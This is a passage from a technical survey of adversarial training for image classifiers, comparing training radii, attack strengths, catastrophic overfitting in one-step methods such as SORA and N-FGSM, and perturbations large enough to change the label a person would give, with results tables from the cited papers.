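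The ordinary ResNet18 scored only 66.0%, but it is a poor baseline. Its clean accuracy was 85.58%, while the smaller seven-layer network in *CTBENCH* reached 91.27% with ordinary training, so the benefit of adversarial training may look larger than it is. This doesn't affect the comparison among the adversarially trained networks.

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with TRADES at 4/255 improved accuracy on corrupted medical images in four of five datasets. On retinal scans, accuracy under corruption rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. The study used only one training radius, so a smaller one might have done better on these images too.

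### How weak attacks could distort the results

Twenty steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack. If PGD missed equally many adversarial examples on every network, all the measured accuracies would be too high, but the comparisons between networks would still hold. If it missed more of them on networks trained at large radii, the best training radius would appear larger than it is.

Errors of this kind can easily exceed the gains being measured. Gowal, Qin and colleagues describe a network trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, that scored 71.08% under 20 steps of PGD and 60.63% under their stronger attacks. In another comparison, they changed only the loss that the attacker maximises during training. Under 40 steps of PGD, the network trained using the margin as this loss scored 54.72%, compared with 53.87% for the standard network. Under the stronger attacks, the standard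 network scored higher, at 50.80% compared with 48.79%.

Sridhar and colleagues also rounded the outputs of ResNet18's first layer down to multiples of 1/8, then attacked the network at 8/255 in two ways. One attack reused perturbations computed for the unrounded network. The other computed gradients through the rounded network, treating the rounding as if it changed nothing.

| Training radius | Without rounding | Rounding, reused perturbations | Rounding, new gradients |
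|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 19.37% | 24.48% | 20.78% |
| 8/255 | 48.77% | 51.00% | 48.74% |

Most of the apparent gain disappeared under the second attack, and for the network trained at 8/255 all of it did.

The main effect of training radius is too large for such errors to explain easily. When attacked at 8/255, ResNet18 scores 19% after training at 2/255 and 49% after training at 8/255. The further gain of two to four points from training above 8/255 is less certain, although Gowal, Qin and colleagues also measured a smaller gain with stronger attacks.

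### Rankings at a single radius

The ResNet18 networks trained at 4/255 and 12/255 have almost the same accuracy when attacked at 4/255, at 65.46% and 65.20%. The network trained at 4/255 is eight points more accurate at 2/255, while the one trained at 12/255 is sixteen points more accurate at 8/255. Testing only at 4/255 would therefore miss how much the two networks differ at other radii.

Risse and colleagues also found that which of two defences is more robust can depend on the radius. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional layers, at three radii. Two of the defences use maximum-margin regularisation, which penalises a network for placing its decision boundary close to the training images.

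| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified training of Wong and Kolter | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at a few more radii can't rule out such reversals. For any two non-overlapping sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more accurate at every radius in the first set and the other is more accurate at every radius in the second. This is possible because the only constraint on an accuracy curve is that it can't rise as the radius grows, so two staircase-shaped curves can cross repeatedly.

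RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for robustness, ranks CIFAR-10 defences at one radius per norm, 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. It uses AutoAttack, a strong test that combines versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. This reduces the risk of ranking a defence highly because an attack failed, but testing at one radius doesn't show at what radius one defence overtakes another. MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard from 2023, tests nine types of attack at 20 strengths each.

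Liang and colleagues suggest that crossing curves may also explain the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On this view, an ordinary network is the most robust at radius zero, and an adversarially trained network is the most robust at some larger radius.

### The highest accuracies at 8/255

In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues raised the record CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.53% to 65.88% with the extra photographs, and from 53.74% to 57.20% without them. They combined TRADES with a network of 267 million weights, a smoother replacement for the ReLU, and averaging of the weights over the course of training. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

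Rounding the radius can affect measured accuracy. Liang and colleagues attacked the 2020 network at 0.03, a common rounding of 8/255 (0.0314). Their combined attacks reduced its accuracy to 67.26%, which is 1.4 points above the AutoAttack result at 8/255. The WideResNet that Sridhar and colleagues trained at 8/255 loses about 4.6 points per 1/255 near that radius, so the rounding alone could account for the difference.

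A network's record accuracy under attack at 8/255 doesn't determine its accuracy at larger radii. The accuracy of Sridhar and colleagues' WideResNet fell from 53.72% at 8/255 to 44.65% at 10/255 and 35.93% at 12/255, which gives a rough idea of the likely decline. The record networks are larger and were trained on more data, so their accuracy may fall at a different rate.

### Distances and the number of perturbations

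Measuring each image's distance to the decision boundary removes the need to choose a test radius. Liang and colleagues did this for 88 CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained against attacks that limit visible change, as measured by the network's internal activations. The l-infinity distances averaged 7.6/255, with a standard deviation of 5.6/255. Because the distances vary this much, accuracy falls gradually as the attack radius grows.

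The distance measured for a single photograph is less reliable than the average. Liang and colleagues ran two search methods. The average results were nearly the same, but the difference between the two methods on a single photograph had a standard deviation of 1.8/255. Both methods can only overestimate the true distance, so the smaller result for each photograph is the better estimate.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, asked how rare successful perturbations are. For l-infinity attacks, they first moved every pixel value up or down at random by the full radius. They then let PGD choose the direction for a random subset of $m$ values and searched for the smallest $m$ that fooled the network. The average of this smallest $m$ over 100 random starts is the image's adversarial sparsity. If the successful sign patterns were scattered at random, a sparsity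 of $s$ would mean that roughly one pattern in $2^s$ fools the network.

At 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a sparsity of 57, and one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had a sparsity of 277. The larger network of Gowal, Qin and colleagues was more accurate under attack, at 62.5% against 47.19% for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but its sparsity was only 215. This may be because Olivier and Raj average only over the pictures on which the attack still succeeds. A better defence protects the easier pictures first, which leaves the most vulnerable ones in the average.

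Sparsity also distinguishes networks at radii where their accuracy is close to zero. Olivier and Raj adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at an l2 radius of 0.5 and attacked it at much larger radii, where both it and an ordinary network had almost no accuracy left. The adversarially trained network's sparsity was more than five times the ordinary network's. Higher sparsity helps against an attacker who controls only part of the image, but an attacker who can change every pixel needs just one successful perturbation.

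The sparsity curve also had a small peak at the training radius. Olivier and Raj count only adversarial perturbations whose size equals the radius, and they suggest that training removed some of these without removing slightly smaller ones. An accuracy curve can't show such a peak because accuracy never rises as the radius grows.

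## Why training at a larger radius can collapse

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training at a somewhat larger radius than the test radius often helped. But a larger radius makes the training objective harder to optimise. Beyond some point, the training loss may stop falling, or it may fall only because the network has learned to defeat the particular attack used in training. Both failures can happen even at radii where a robust network exists.

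### A loss that stops falling

Shaeiri and colleagues adversarially trained MNIST networks from random weights at a range of radii. Above a radius of about 0.35, training failed to reduce the loss. The same happened with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 above about 16/255. The loss was measured on the training images, so the problem was not just poor generalisation to new ones.

Training can get stuck in this way because an attacker cannot raise the loss of a network that ignores the image. If such a network gives each of ten digits a probability of 1/10, its loss is ln 10, about 2.3. To reduce that loss, the network has to start using the pixels, and an attacker with a large radius can exploit its early, crude use of them to raise the loss.

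A simplified model of black-and-white digits, which Shaeiri and colleagues analysed for another purpose, can illustrate the problem. Each of two classes has its own black-and-white pattern, and every pixel matches its class's pattern with probability $1/2 + t$. The best robust classifier rounds each pixel to black or white and picks the closer pattern. An attacker with a radius below 0.5 can't change any rounded pixel, so this classifier loses no accuracy.

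Now suppose that training begins with a linear score, in which each pixel where the patterns differ has a small weight $w$. Measured from mid-grey, such a pixel adds $tw$ to the margin on average, and the attacker takes away $\varepsilon w$. The average effect of using the pixel is therefore

$$(t - \varepsilon)\,w.$$

With $t = 0.3$ and a radius of 0.2, using the pixels helps, so training increases the weights. At a radius of 0.4, using them hurts, so training pushes the weights back towards zero, even though rounding the pixels would still work perfectly. Real networks are not linear, but the same problem may occur in their first training steps.

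### Starting from a smaller radius

Shaeiri and colleagues addressed this with a warm start, taking the weights of a network trained at 0.3 and training for five more epochs at 0.4. The resulting network scored 90% at 0.4 and 94% at 0.3, the latter three points higher than the network trained only at 0.3. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help.

Raising the radius by 0.01 per epoch, from 0 to 0.4, worked equally well on MNIST, with 95% accuracy at 0.3 and 91% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, however, Shaeiri and colleagues tried several linear and exponential schedules, and the resulting networks either had poor attacked accuracy or overfitted. Only the warm start worked there, with these results under 200 steps of PGD:

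| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the training radius to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and increased accuracy against perturbations of that size by 14 points. Raising it to 32/255 lowered the training loss, but the network labelled only a third of clean photographs correctly, and its 16% accuracy against perturbations of 32/255 was not far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

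To see why the warm start helps, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. With random starting weights, the loss was convex at small radii but became non-convex as the radius grew. With a warm start, it was nearly convex even at the larger radius. The loss at the old radius also stayed low along the whole line, so training only had to search among weights that were already robust at 0.3. That would explain why five epochs were enough. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an obstacle on one straight line doesn't rule out a way around it in such a high-dimensional space.

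### Training at 0.4 without a warm start

Shaeiri and colleagues concluded that training from random weights at a radius of 0.4 was not feasible. They had tried another initialisation, two optimisers with several learning rates, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, a ResNet-18 and various PGD settings.

This failure does not always occur. One of the networks that Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained had an attacked error of only 5.52% at 0.4. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's retraining at 0.4 also succeeded.

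Gowal and colleagues may have succeeded because they trained with seven PGD steps, while Shaeiri and colleagues used 20 at this radius. An attack with fewer steps is weaker and reduces the margin less, which may let the network start learning. Gowal and colleagues also increased the radius gradually when training with IBP. If they did the same in adversarial training, Shaeiri and colleagues would have predicted their success.

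The architectures also differed: Shaeiri and colleagues took theirs from a TensorFlow tutorial, while Gowal and colleagues trained networks with two, four and five convolutional layers. Network size alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the ResNet-18 also failed, and Gowal and colleagues' largest adversarially trained network did worse than their medium one.

The length of training may matter more. Shaeiri and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, and none of the variations they list is a longer run. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained for 150 epochs. Training at 0.4 from random weights may therefore be slow and unreliable, but not impossible. No experiment has varied schedule, architecture and training length one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

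### When the network defeats the training attack

A falling loss doesn't guarantee success either. Shaeiri and colleagues also warm-started a network at a radius of 0.5, where no classifier can beat guessing, yet its accuracy under attack was 80%.

The attack was too weak. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced the accuracy to 30%, and 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself instead of only its signs reduced it to between 14% and 20%. When Shaeiri and colleagues also used a finer attack during training, the final training loss doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under that attack was only 30%. Training had apparently made the first network's loss surface so irregular that large PGD steps missed the adversarial examples.

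The network trained at 0.4 passed the same tests. Its accuracy hardly changed under the stronger attacks or under a search that tried 100 million random perturbations for each of 128 pictures. But when Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network from random weights at 0.4 with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), it only seemed robust.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs far less computation than training with PGD. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with discovering it in 2020. They made one-step training work by starting the attack from a random point in the cube, and they stopped training early when accuracy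 under PGD dropped.

Kim and colleagues followed such a network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 over 200 epochs. It first collapsed at epoch 22, recovered around epoch 45, then collapsed permanently soon after epoch 71. The final collapse began 240 batches into an epoch. The gradient of the loss grew to about 35 times its earlier size, and the perturbations found by seven-step PGD became smaller on average.

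The shrinking perturbations suggested that the network was failing close to the original pictures. To measure this, Kim and colleagues considered the pictures that a network labels correctly both before the attack and after a full one-step perturbation. They then tested 100 points between the two versions. Their distortion measure is the share of these pictures that the network gets wrong at some intermediate point, where the perturbation is

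$$k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \qquad 0 < k < 1.$$

Distortion appeared when accuracy under PGD collapsed, disappeared when it recovered, and returned when it collapsed again. Networks trained with two-step PGD or with TRADES never had distortion. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise found that after the collapse, steps of 20% or 60% of the full length fooled a network more often than the full step did.

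The effect is large. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with the one-step attack and one with ten-step PGD, both at 8/255.

| Test radius | One-step training, one-step attack | One-step training, PGD | PGD training, one-step attack | PGD training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
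| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The first network's accuracy under the one-step attack more than doubles as the perturbation size rises from 3/255 to 5/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, because the network does well at particular perturbation sizes and badly at others. When they trained at larger radii, the peak in accuracy moved to larger perturbations.

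These results are consistent with the rule that true robustness can't rise with the radius. The one-step attack tests only one point in the cube per picture, at the full distance, and a network can classify that point correctly while misclassifying points closer in. The PGD results show that true robust accuracy is close to zero at every radius in the table.

### Why larger radii make the collapse more likely

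The one-step attack assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the edge of the cube. Write $g$ for the gradient at the picture, $p$ for the signs of its entries and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives. After a step of size $\alpha$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x + \alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,p^{\mathsf T} H p,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g$. The attack relies on the second term and ignores the third, which grows with the square of the step. If $p^{\mathsf T} H p$ is negative, the loss reaches a peak at

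$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^{\mathsf T} H p}$$

and then falls. A short step stops before the peak, while a long one can overshoot it and land where the loss is lower. Training on that point teaches the network nothing about the worse perturbations in between, and may make them worse still.

The experiments in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) fit this account. When the researchers grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size, larger steps made catastrophic overfitting more likely in every group. The images with the largest gradients caused it at smaller steps than the others did.

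Catastrophic overfitting also removes the benefit of training at a radius larger than the test radius. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that multi-step training gained some robustness from a larger radius, but one-step training did not, with or without a random start, because of this overfitting. One-step training could use larger radii with the paper's own method, which keeps the loss surface flatter.

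### Shorter steps, more noise and adaptive steps

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse, and argued that randomness isn't important in itself. They proposed a penalty that keeps the gradient at an image aligned with the gradient at a random nearby point, which makes the loss surface closer to linear.

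Kim and colleagues instead kept the direction of the one-step attack and varied its length. They divided the full perturbation into several equal parts, ran the network at each division, and trained on the shortest perturbation that caused a misclassification. If none did, they used the full perturbation. This prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiment, but each division required another run through the network.

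N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds more noise before the step and doesn't clip the result back to the cube. The step then starts from more varied points, which makes it harder for the network to learn one fixed distance.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates where the loss peaks. After a step of size $\alpha$, it compares the new slope in the attack direction with the old one. If a fraction $v$ of the slope remains, a straight-line extrapolation puts the peak at $\alpha/(1-v)$. When half the slope remains after 4/255, for example, the estimate is 8/255. In practice SORA uses a running average of $v$ and a fixed numerator of 0.02, and limits the result to twice the training radius:

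$$\alpha^* = \min\!\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\Big).$$

Each pixel value then gets its own random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$. Training already computes almost everything needed to find the new slope, and SORA applies the estimate to the next batch, so the adjustment takes very little extra computation.

A related quantity, the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after the step, can give early warning of a collapse. In one run, Teymourian and colleagues found that it began to drop at around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under the one-step attack and PGD visibly separated.

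They also trained networks at four radii on CIFAR-10. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD. ATAS is the adaptive method from the 2022 paper on step sizes, and MultiGrad is a one-step method from 2021.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.62% / 43.33% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
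| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

All four methods work at 4/255, but ATAS has largely failed by 12/255 and MultiGrad collapses completely at 16/255. The collapse doesn't show in MultiGrad's clean accuracy, which is slightly higher at 16/255 than at 12/255. SORA and N-FGSM have nearly equal robust accuracy up to 12/255. At 16/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy is two points higher than SORA's, but its clean accuracy is six points lower. Both could still be trained at 16/255 without a warm start, so the stall that Shaeiri and colleagues saw just above that radius may also depend on the training method.

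Many of the training perturbations in this comparison are larger than the stated radius. N-FGSM usually adds noise of up to $2\varepsilon$ to each pixel value, then takes a step of $\varepsilon$. A value can therefore move by up to $3\varepsilon$, and if the noise and the step direction are unrelated, about half of the values move by more than $\varepsilon$. The same is true of SORA when it uses its largest step, which it does for almost all of its training on CIFAR-10. At a nominal radius of 8/255, both methods train on many changes larger than 8/255, and some of their robustness may come from this. When Teymourian and colleagues raised SORA's limit from $1.5\varepsilon$ to $2.5\varepsilon$, clean accuracy fell from about 84% to 76% and accuracy under PGD rose from about 45% to 49%, much as they would with a larger training radius.

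SORA's advantage is clearer on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. At 8/255, it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept 1.90%. N-FGSM's accuracy was 18.84% under ten-step PGD, so even a multi-step attack can miss most of a collapse. However, Teymourian and colleagues tuned two of SORA's settings on PathMNIST but left N-FGSM at its standard settings. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST to 37.08%, although it lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA is also sensitive to its settings on PathMNIST, where raising its numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered its PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%.

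## Perturbations large enough to change what an image shows

Even when adversarial training at a large radius succeeds, it may produce an undesirable classifier. It trains the network to give every image within the radius the original image's label. If a person would see something else in some of those images, a network that learns to do this perfectly will misclassify them.

### Digits that people relabel

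In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe two opposite failures. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the perturbation changes the network's label but not the label a person would give. In an invariance-based one, it changes the label a person would give but not the network's. PGD searches only for the first kind, since any network label other than the original counts as a success.

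For a picture $x$ with the label $y$, the smallest perturbation that changes the human label has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{a person assigns } x+\delta \text{ to a class other than } y\}.$$

A network that gives the same label to every image within a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ around $x$ must be wrong about at least one of them. But a network that keeps its label only up to $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may still be fooled by larger perturbations that don't change what the picture shows. In one ImageNet example, an l2 perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. No single l2 radius includes the noise and excludes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

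To alter an MNIST digit, the researchers rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of another class to find the version closest to the original. They then moved each pixel value of the original towards that version's, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. This method used no neural network. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

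| Alteration | Success at 0.3 | Success at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 100 digits | 21% | 37% |
| By hand, 50 digits | 26% | 88% |

These figures imply a limit on how robust an MNIST classifier should be. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer whenever an alteration changed the digit people saw, and the usual test would count each change as an error. If the hand-altered digits are typical, that classifier's accuracy under attack could be at most about 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. The networks that score 90% or more at 0.4 after adversarial training are therefore too robust.

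When the automatic alterations succeeded in changing the label people gave an image, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 gave the new label 0% of the time at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but every robust network tested did worse than the ordinary one.

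PGD reduces the accuracy of that same adversarially trained network to 7% at a perturbation size of 0.4, just beyond its training radius. At this size, PGD can change the network's answer on almost any digit, yet the network usually misses the new label when the digit really has changed. The sharp drop in its accuracy therefore does not mean that its answers have begun to match people's.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically at that radius, it gave the original test label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is now wrong for many of these pictures, and a tighter bound or a better verifier would not reveal this.

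They then trained networks at four radii and attacked them with PGD.

| Training radius | Attacked accuracy at 0.3 | Attacked accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 lost nearly all their accuracy on perturbations 0.1 larger than their training radius. The run at 0.4 began with an epoch at a third of the radius, which may have helped it avoid the optimisation failure described earlier. The larger the training radius, the less often the networks agreed with people on altered digits. Even the network trained at 0.2 agreed less often than an ordinary network on alterations of 0.3 and 0.4. Adversarial training thus gave little protection beyond the training radius, but it caused excessive invariance there too.

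Test accuracy doesn't show the problem because MNIST contains only centred, straightened, nearly black-and-white digits, unlike the altered ones. A network can therefore rely on features that work only within the dataset. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an eight, even under perturbations of 0.4, but it is a poor guide for drawings in general. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, such features became less useful and the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

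### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l-infinity distance between images of different classes and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Attack radius they used | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Half that distance |
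|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

A few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels were first removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In all four datasets, the distances from test pictures to training pictures of another class were slightly larger than the distances between training pictures of different classes.

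Half the distance matters because two balls of radius $r$ don't overlap if their centres are more than $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that chooses the class nearest to the image is perfectly accurate and robust up to $r$. The proof resembles the nearest-neighbour argument of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, except that it assumes the full extent of each class is known.

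On this view, accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and the trade-off comes from current training methods. The gap between training and test results supports this. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 93% accuracy under attack on its training pictures but only 43.5% on test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised a TRADES network's accuracy on attacked test pictures from 48.58% to 52.32%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in getting robust classifiers to generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

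Both papers can be right, because the closest image of a different class may be outside the dataset. MNIST training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, yet a person with an image editor could usually turn one digit into another within a distance of 0.4. The edited digit has grey strokes that the dataset lacks, but people can still read it.

The l-infinity norm makes the gap between MNIST classes look especially wide. Most pixels are near black or white, so two digits usually differ by nearly 1 in at least one pixel, even if both are threes. A large l-infinity distance is therefore weak evidence that two digits look different.

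The two papers also define a correct answer differently. Under the theorem of Yang and colleagues, an answer is correct if it matches the label of the original picture. At a radius of 0.3, the theorem allows a classifier that is perfectly robust on the MNIST pictures they measured. That classifier would be wrong whenever a change within that radius leads people to label the digit differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results on datasets don't imply perfect robustness on the full range of possible pictures.

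The smallest perturbation that can change what people see in a colour photograph is less certain. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" changed the apparent class, for example from a house to a road. This claim comes from inspecting the attacked images, so it doesn't establish how common the effect is. A survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image at 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed one, but it asked only whether images had been altered, not whether their apparent class had changed.

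### Training at 16/255 on CIFAR-10

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat perturbations of 8/255 as safely below the size that changes what a CIFAR-10 image shows, and 32/255 as well above it for many images. At 16/255, some perturbations change what an image shows and others don't. They trained networks at 8/255 and 16/255 with several existing methods. GAMA is a strong gradient attack, and Square is a random search attack that uses no gradients.

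| Method and training radius | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |

With PGD training, the larger radius raised accuracy under the GAMA attack at 16/255 by 11 points but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. With TRADES, the larger radius lowered every reported accuracy, even at the new training radius. Unlike PGD training, TRADES uses the correct label only for the clean image and penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack.

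Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict in the training objective. In their example, an attack at 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer. The model is trained to label this image "frog", although similar images in the training set are labeled "deer".

This conflict can't fully explain the TRADES result, because it also arises in PGD training, which still improved robustness at 16/255. The training attack may also matter. TRADES searches for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, and Addepalli and colleagues note that this attack is weaker than one that maximises the ordinary loss. They did not test whether this caused the failure at 16/255.

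### Separating perturbations that keep the label from those that change it

Addepalli and colleagues call a person's judgement the "oracle" and divide the perturbed images within a given radius of the original into two sets. People give oracle-invariant images the same label as the original and oracle-sensitive images a different one. Ideally, a network would keep its original label for the first set and adopt the new human label for the second.

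Whether a large perturbation changes what an image shows depends partly on the network under attack. An ordinary network relies on faint patterns that people ignore, so a gradient attack on it adds what looks like noise. An adversarially trained network relies more on visible features, so a large gradient attack on it tends to add visible features of another class. Low accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 may therefore include cases where the network's prediction changed correctly. Addepalli and colleagues therefore judge robustness at 16/255 mainly by Square and RayS, which search without gradients and usually leave the original object recognisable. They illustrate this distinction with example images but do not measure it in a human study.

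Nobody can label every attacked image during training, so Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) uses a different attack to generate each kind. On CIFAR-10, training starts with a perturbation radius of 4/255, which rises steadily towards 16/255 after the first quarter of the epochs. Up to 12/255, the method resembles TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the network's weights. Beyond 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

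One kind of step allows for pictures that may have changed class. It finds a perturbation $\hat\delta$ at a radius of 24/255, then clips it to the current radius to get $\tilde\delta$. The network's probabilities for the clipped picture should match the mixture

$$\alpha\,f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,f(x+\hat\delta),$$

where $f$ gives the network's predicted probabilities and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives a clean frog a 90% probability of being a frog, and gives the version at 24/255 only 20%. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target for the clipped picture is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. The network may become less sure that it sees a frog, but the target still favours "frog". The method uses the network's own prediction at 24/255 as a substitute for a person's.

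The other kind of step looks for perturbations that keep the human label. Its attack maximises

$$L(x+\delta,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta),$$

where LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing the internal activations they cause in a network. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the attack increasingly avoids visible changes to the object. Addepalli and colleagues compute LPIPS with a running average of the network they are training. An ordinary network's activations did not distinguish the two kinds of perturbation, but those of an adversarially trained one did.

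With ResNet-18, the full OA-AT method reached 50.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best baseline, AWP, which adds weight perturbation to TRADES, reached 49.87% with almost the same clean accuracy. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, OA-AT reached 58.04% at 8/255, compared with 56.17% for AWP. Under the combination of Square and RayS at 16/255, OA-AT reached 35.31% and AWP 30.87%.

To find the source of the gains, Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with parts of the method removed, as reported in the paper's *Supplementary Material*. In the middle two rows below, the network always has to match its prediction on the clean image, and the attack does not use LPIPS.

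| Training | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| Fixed 16/255, no special steps | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising radius, no special steps | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Raising the radius gradually recovered 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the two special steps recovered another three. So a good part of the clean accuracy lost by training at 16/255 was due to how training reached that radius, not to labels that no longer fit the perturbed images. The special steps also improved accuracy at 8/255, but slightly lowered it under both attacks at 16/255. The improvement over AWP under the Square attack comes from the rest of the method.

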